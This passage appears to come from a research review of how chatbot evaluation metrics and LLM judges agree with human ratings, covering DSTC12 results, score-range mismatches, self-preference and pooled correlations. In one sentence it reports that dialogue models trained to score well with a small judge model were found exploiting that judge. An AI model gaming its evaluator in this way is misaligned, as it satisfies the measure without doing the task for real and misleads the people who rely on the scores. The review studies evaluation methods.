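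The organisers noticed that all the metrics favoured the Mistral chatbot, while people ranked it much lower. They think this probably explains the large drop in correlations from the development data to the test data. A rough calculation suggests that one bot could have this effect. Suppose a metric correlates at 0.40 with people's ratings within each of six bots, and the bots are otherwise equal. If the metric then rates one bot a standard deviation higher and people rate it a standard deviation lower, the overall correlation falls to 0.23.

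Team 1 (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) gives another explanation in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, which is that the development and test data had different score ranges. In the development data, scores for relevance, repetition, proactivity and curiosity ran from 0 to 100, although most were between 6 and 10. In the test data, all four ran from 1 to 10.

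| Dimension | Correlation on held-out development data | Correlation on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Non-repetition | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Proactivity | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Curiosity | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Talent | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Capability | −0.21 | 0.24 |

These figures are for the team's regression model, which was trained on rated conversations. The four large falls are on the same four dimensions that have the strange range. The development data came from two collections a year apart, and the cluster between 6 and 10 suggests that one used a ten-point scale and the other a 100-point scale. If so, the model could have reached 0.79 by identifying which collection each conversation came from, without learning anything about relevance. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting and inconsistent ratings, which would fit this explanation.

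It isn't clear who the raters were. The overview describes students who filled in a survey after their own chats, but the team reports that the organisers said Mechanical Turk workers or lab members had rated the chats.

### Language models as judges

In other recent studies, agreement between language models and people ranges from almost none to very close. The highest figures tend to come from tasks with clear criteria. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, people and models checked replies against the same written rubrics. Across 1,712 observations, six model judges agreed with people at a kappa of 0.77 to 0.87. The researchers excluded the tested audio models as judges because models may rate their own output too highly.

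*StoryMI* (2026) found much weaker agreement between model and human scores on generated therapy dialogues. Correlations were 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress, but less than 0.10 for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapeutic method. Human raters agreed well with each other on adherence (a kappa of 0.79), so noise in their ratings can't explain the low correlation there. The model scores probably failed to capture something that the human raters noticed.

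High correlations can also be misleading when they combine several systems. In *MultiTalk* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with several speakers, scores from the judge model Gemma-4-31B had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with people's final scores across 100 samples, 20 from each of five systems. If one system was much worse than the rest, the judge could get a high correlation just by distinguishing it from the others, as Plátek and colleagues' system did. Correlations within each system would show whether this happened, though 20 samples would give only rough estimates. The pooled figure may be good enough for choosing between the five systems.

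An evaluation can also hide the difficult cases by leaving them out of the count. *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, a coding benchmark, counted only pairs of systems whose human ratings differed significantly. The judge ordered most of these pairs correctly for coherence and all of them for naturalness, but developers often need help comparing the pairs that were left out.

An LLM judge may also be too generous to strong bots. For *EmplifAI* (2026), crowdworkers and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 100 Japanese medical dialogues. Their scores correlated moderately or strongly for most bots, but not for GPT. Crowdworkers found more to criticise in GPT's replies, whereas Gemini gave them near-perfect scores, which offer little help in improving the bot.

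Such generous scores need not mean that a judge favours its own model, since Gemini was rating a competitor's. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) tested GPT-4o for such favouritism by comparing its scores with those of three trained annotators. The gap between GPT-4o's scores and the annotators' was about the same for GPT-4o's own dialogues as for other models'.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two models can share a preference, such as one for longer replies, that people don't have. For *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with a much smaller and cheaper judge after finding that the two correlated above 0.5 on two qualities. Claude's scores had correlated only modestly with people's on other qualities. The researchers then trained dialogue models to score well with the small judge and found examples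 of models exploiting it.

The same problem affects an earlier and much larger comparison, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023), which tested 30 models on 12 datasets, calculating correlations within each dataset before averaging them. To save money, the researchers used GPT-4 to score dimensions that lacked human ratings. Of the 2,030 whole conversations, 1,905 had only GPT-4's scores, including 500 from See and colleagues' study, whose workers had answered different questions. The conversation-level results therefore mostly measure the models' agreement with GPT-4. The researchers did, however, use only human ratings to calculate GPT-4's own performance.

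### Bad judges, noisy ratings or different bots?

A correlation of 0.168 could mean that the metrics are poor, that the human ratings are unreliable, or that the bots are now too similar for metrics or raters to tell apart, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

If noise is the problem, human raters will also disagree with each other. Noise in DSTC12 could be considerable because each conversation has only one rating, which limits how high any correlation can go. The DSTC11 organisers accepted only American workers with an approval rate above 97% and more than 1,000 completed tasks, and still found that agreement was "near random" unless they also limited the work to a pool of people they knew. But random noise pulls correlations towards zero for every bot, so it doesn't easily explain why several metrics overrated the same one.

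If the bots have become more alike, the same metric should still do well on older bots. Suppose a metric correlates at r with ratings of a varied set of bots, and a new set has only a fraction u of the old spread in quality. If the metric is otherwise just as accurate, the new correlation is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.35 when the spread is halved. This explanation is plausible for DSTC12 because its development conversations included GPT-3 and BlenderBot 3, while the test set had only newer and stronger bots.

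If the automatic judge is the problem, human raters will agree with each other and another judge may do better. *StoryMI*'s result for adherence fits this. A judge includes its prompt as well as its model. When Plátek and colleagues improved their prompt and used a newer version of ChatGPT, the pooled correlation for appropriateness rose from 0.49 to 0.60 on the same replies. The DSTC12 limit of 13 billion parameters excluded the strongest judges of 2025, let alone those of late 2026, so the result of 0.168 is weak evidence of what current models can do.

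The DSTC12 data alone can't show which of these explanations is right, but the organisers have kept the competition open as a benchmark. If two or three new readers rated each of the 120 test conversations, researchers could calculate how closely people agree. They could then have a current model rate the same conversations and check whether it also gives Mistral higher scores.
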